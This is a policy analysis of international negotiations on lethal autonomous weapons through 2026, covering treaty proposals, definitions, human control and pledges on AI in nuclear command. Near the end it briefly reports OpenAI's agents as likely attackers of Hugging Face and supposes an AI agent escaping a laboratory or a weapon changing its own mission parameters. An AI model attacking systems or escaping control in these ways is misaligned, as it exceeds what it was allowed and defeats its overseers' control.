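Autonomous weapons have proved harder to agree on. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first agreed to discuss them in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control over force* (2018) reports that most states at a meeting that year wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed it. In 2021 the parties agreed only to ten more days of talks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for that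 result.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict how armed forces use the others. Few want to ban them all, since that would include the guns that protect ships from missiles. Supporters disagree about which weapons to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, Anews reports. A narrower approach would ban only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

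| Weapon | Red Cross approach | Narrower approach |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Restrict | Restrict |
| A drone that searches an area for tanks | Restrict | Restrict |
| A drone that searches an area for people to attack | Prohibit | Depends on whether it can tell fighters from civilians |
| A weapon whose effects nobody can predict | Prohibit | Prohibit if it cannot be aimed at a lawful target |

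The two approaches differ mainly on drones that hunt people. Soldiers are lawful targets, so an army can argue that a sufficiently accurate machine should be allowed to attack them. But fighters are harder to identify than tanks. A farmer with a rifle may or may not be a fighter, and a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering. The narrower approach also adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its main value would be to spell out what the law requires.

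### What the experts agreed in September

The parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the contents the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that humanitarian law applies, and require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with it. They also cover accountability and measures to reduce risk, including a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

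The definition of an autonomous weapon took the most care. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft, described a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained in September that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. On that reading, an air-defence system with an automatic mode would seem to count even while its crew approves every shot.

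The chair also distinguished weapons that attack a group of targets people have picked, such as one particular formation, from weapons that pick their own targets within a category. By this distinction, which is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, only the second kind is autonomous.

States made concessions to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. It says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

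Hours before the experts adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the elements create no new legal obligations and the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law. Türkiye's reading does not settle what the elements mean, but a text it could accept on these terms leaves much for a treaty to add.

### The outcome in November

The parties held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said delegations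 had agreed on "develop" instead. Other accounts say the mandate uses "elaborate".

The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and are then to recommend its legal form. Thöni said the parties would decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

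Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the experts' new mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The experts must now produce an instrument, where previously they had to produce elements of one. But any party can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding, and nothing in the mandate makes that less likely in 2028 than in 2026.

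Press accounts differ over who was responsible for the weakened outcome. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition but lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Swiss broadcaster RTS named only the United States and Russia as opponents. Activists quoted by the Los Angeles Times accused both countries of blocking stronger language, although the newspaper itself says most of the obstruction that week came from Russia.

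These accounts are compatible if we distinguish opposing a treaty from obstructing the meeting. Several governments opposed binding rules. Russia also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure, Cyprus Mail reports, and the conference never carried out its planned review of the convention. Because a single objection can block a proposal, a government that dislikes it can stay quiet while another blocks it. The public record therefore can't show whether the United States or Israel would have accepted the stronger mandate if Russia had.

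### Counting the supporters

In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a Red Cross figure reported by Anews. The vote was in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. A similar resolution won 156 votes in 2025. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

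Only about 95 to 100 states called for a binding treaty at the November conference. The gap exists partly because the General Assembly has 193 members, while the CCW has 128 parties. A state can also vote for an "instrument" without wanting it to be binding. The General Assembly vote therefore shows that most governments want some new text, but the conference count is the better guide to how many would accept legal limits.

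The General Assembly votes by majority, so no state could veto negotiations there. Campaigners point out that the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were also negotiated outside the CCW. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against moving the talks, because a separate process could produce rival sets of rules. The mine treaty has greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. If the main producers of autonomous weapons stayed out of a treaty, it would have the least effect where the pressure to automate is strongest.

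### A treaty or existing law

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted binding rules by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots also want a treaty. One of their main arguments concerns responsibility, because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. If a drone attacks a bus it has misclassified as a troop carrier, the commander who launched it may have intended no crime and had good reason to trust the drone. The state may owe compensation, but perhaps nobody can be convicted. A treaty could close this gap by setting out what a commander must know and check before launching.

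The United States prefers to explain existing law. In September its delegation asked for further work on how current rules apply, and for voluntary exchanges in which states describe their own practice. It had proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. It has also said that developing an instrument would take several years and require more sessions and specialised subgroups. That may well be true of a technical subject, but a government that wanted to postpone a treaty would say the same thing.

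Russia's delegate said that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted the need for human control but said each state should decide what form that control takes.

China's position is less clear. In September it supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention, without saying whether they should be binding. Human Rights Watch had listed it in 2021 among the countries calling for new law, but "on use only", so China could support a ban on using certain weapons and still develop them. Its 2018 working paper also defined the weapons of concern very narrowly. They would have to be fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such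 a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict them little.

### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" has been central to the campaign for a treaty. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a binding instrument to ensure such control over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and engaging targets. The word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude cases in which a person presses a button only because a light has come on.

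By December 2025 the experts' draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the September 2026 report refers simply to control and human judgment. Campaigners noticed the change, and one event during the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The dispute is about when a person has to exercise control. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank in a five-kilometre square during the next hour, then has no further contact with it. She chose the weapon, the type of target, the place and the time, but she does not know which tank it will hit or whether a family is sheltering beside it. Italy told the September meeting that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said that control need not be constant or direct. On those views her choices gave her enough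 control, but they did not if a person must judge each attack.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would not solve the problem by itself, since the captain of the Vincennes approved the shot that destroyed an airliner. The less time a commander has to decide during an attack, the stricter a useful standard must be about the limits she sets beforehand.

Vague wording made consensus possible, but if each state decides for itself what counts as control, other states cannot easily show that it has broken the rule. Verification is also difficult, because a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't and differ only in a software setting. The chair's emphasis on what a system can do helps a little, because inspectors would not have to establish how an army had used a weapon in a particular battle. They would still need access to the weapon's software, which armies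 guard closely.

### Pledges on nuclear command

The Geneva talks do not cover nuclear weapons, so governments have dealt with AI in nuclear command through a handful of separate statements.

| Commitment | Who made it | What people should control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
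| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Most UN members, addressing the nuclear powers | Nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI | Recommendation |
| AI channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Nothing specified | Agreement to talk |

None of these creates a legal obligation. The American, British and French governments made their promise in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and described it as long-standing policy, which a later government could change without breaking a treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made theirs at a meeting in Peru, two months before Biden left office. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, joined neither statement.

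The promises still have some value, because a government that has publicly committed itself to human control would suffer politically for abandoning it, and officers who oppose automation can cite the commitment. Governments also give up very little by making these promises, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Much more depends on the steps that lead to a launch decision. On the narrowest reading, the Biden–Xi statement is satisfied as long as a president personally orders the launch, even if AI detected the supposed attack, assessed it as real and drafted the list of responses. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a missile warning was real, but he had no power to launch anything, so replacing him with software would not have broken a promise to keep the final decision human.

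Suppose three officers review a warning in turn, and each mistakes one false alarm in ten for a real attack. If their errors are independent, one false alarm in 1,000 gets past all three. If software replaces the first two officers and passes on whatever the sensors report, one in ten gets past the third, who still makes the final decision. The numbers are invented, and real officers who see the same data would not err independently, but the example shows how a state could keep a promise to leave the final decision to a person and still lose most of the protection that people provide.

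The 2022 statement goes further because it includes actions critical to "informing" a decision, a category that plausibly covers early warning and advice. However, the three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement", and an officer who forwards a machine's assessment is involved in some sense. The statement does not specify how independently people must check such assessments.

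A complete ban on AI in nuclear warning systems could increase the danger. Software that compared radar and satellite data might have identified the false alarm of June 1980 sooner than the duty officers did, and it would give leaders more time to decide. A better rule would require people to assess the original sensor data separately, so that the software serves as an additional check.

The General Assembly resolution is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the whole nuclear command system, not only the decision to launch. The United States and Russia voted against it. The US vote is consistent with US promises to keep the launch decision human, since a government can intend to do that and still not want other countries to set standards for the rest of its command system.

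The newest arrangement came after Donald Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel does not commit either government to keeping people in charge of any system. It could help if an AI agent attacked systems in the other country, or if the two countries' automated weapons exchanged fire, because each government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. For that to work, the other side would have to believe the explanation, and officials would have to know what their own machines had done, which can take time. OpenAI, for example, took several days to identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face.

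### How far human survival enters these texts

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons refer to human survival more than governments do in their agreements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the organization's directors on the "existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems". Most of the dangers it lists are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and loss of accountability. These are serious, but none of them explains how humanity would fail to recover. Like the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, the campaign is mainly about harm that people would commit or permit.

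Kritski and Almeida (July 2026) argued in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that fear of extreme outcomes could create the political will for rules, as it did for nuclear arms control. They meant people using advanced AI in ways that make conflicts faster and more destructive, and explicitly not machines deciding to exterminate humanity. Their historical argument is reasonable, although fear of a rival can also drive an arms race, and the delegations in Geneva disagree about which danger is greater.

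The experts' elements address human survival only indirectly. Keeping people involved in attacks would slow escalation between rival forces, and soldiers who can refuse orders are a check on a government that wants to turn its weapons on its own citizens. But humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, so it would not apply to an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in peacetime. The experts also deleted references to design and development, the stage at which developers could prevent such an escape.

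The Geneva talks have come closest to the problem of machines exceeding their orders in a technical point France raised in September. France listed subjects that the elements had left out and that the experts should return to, including how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission.
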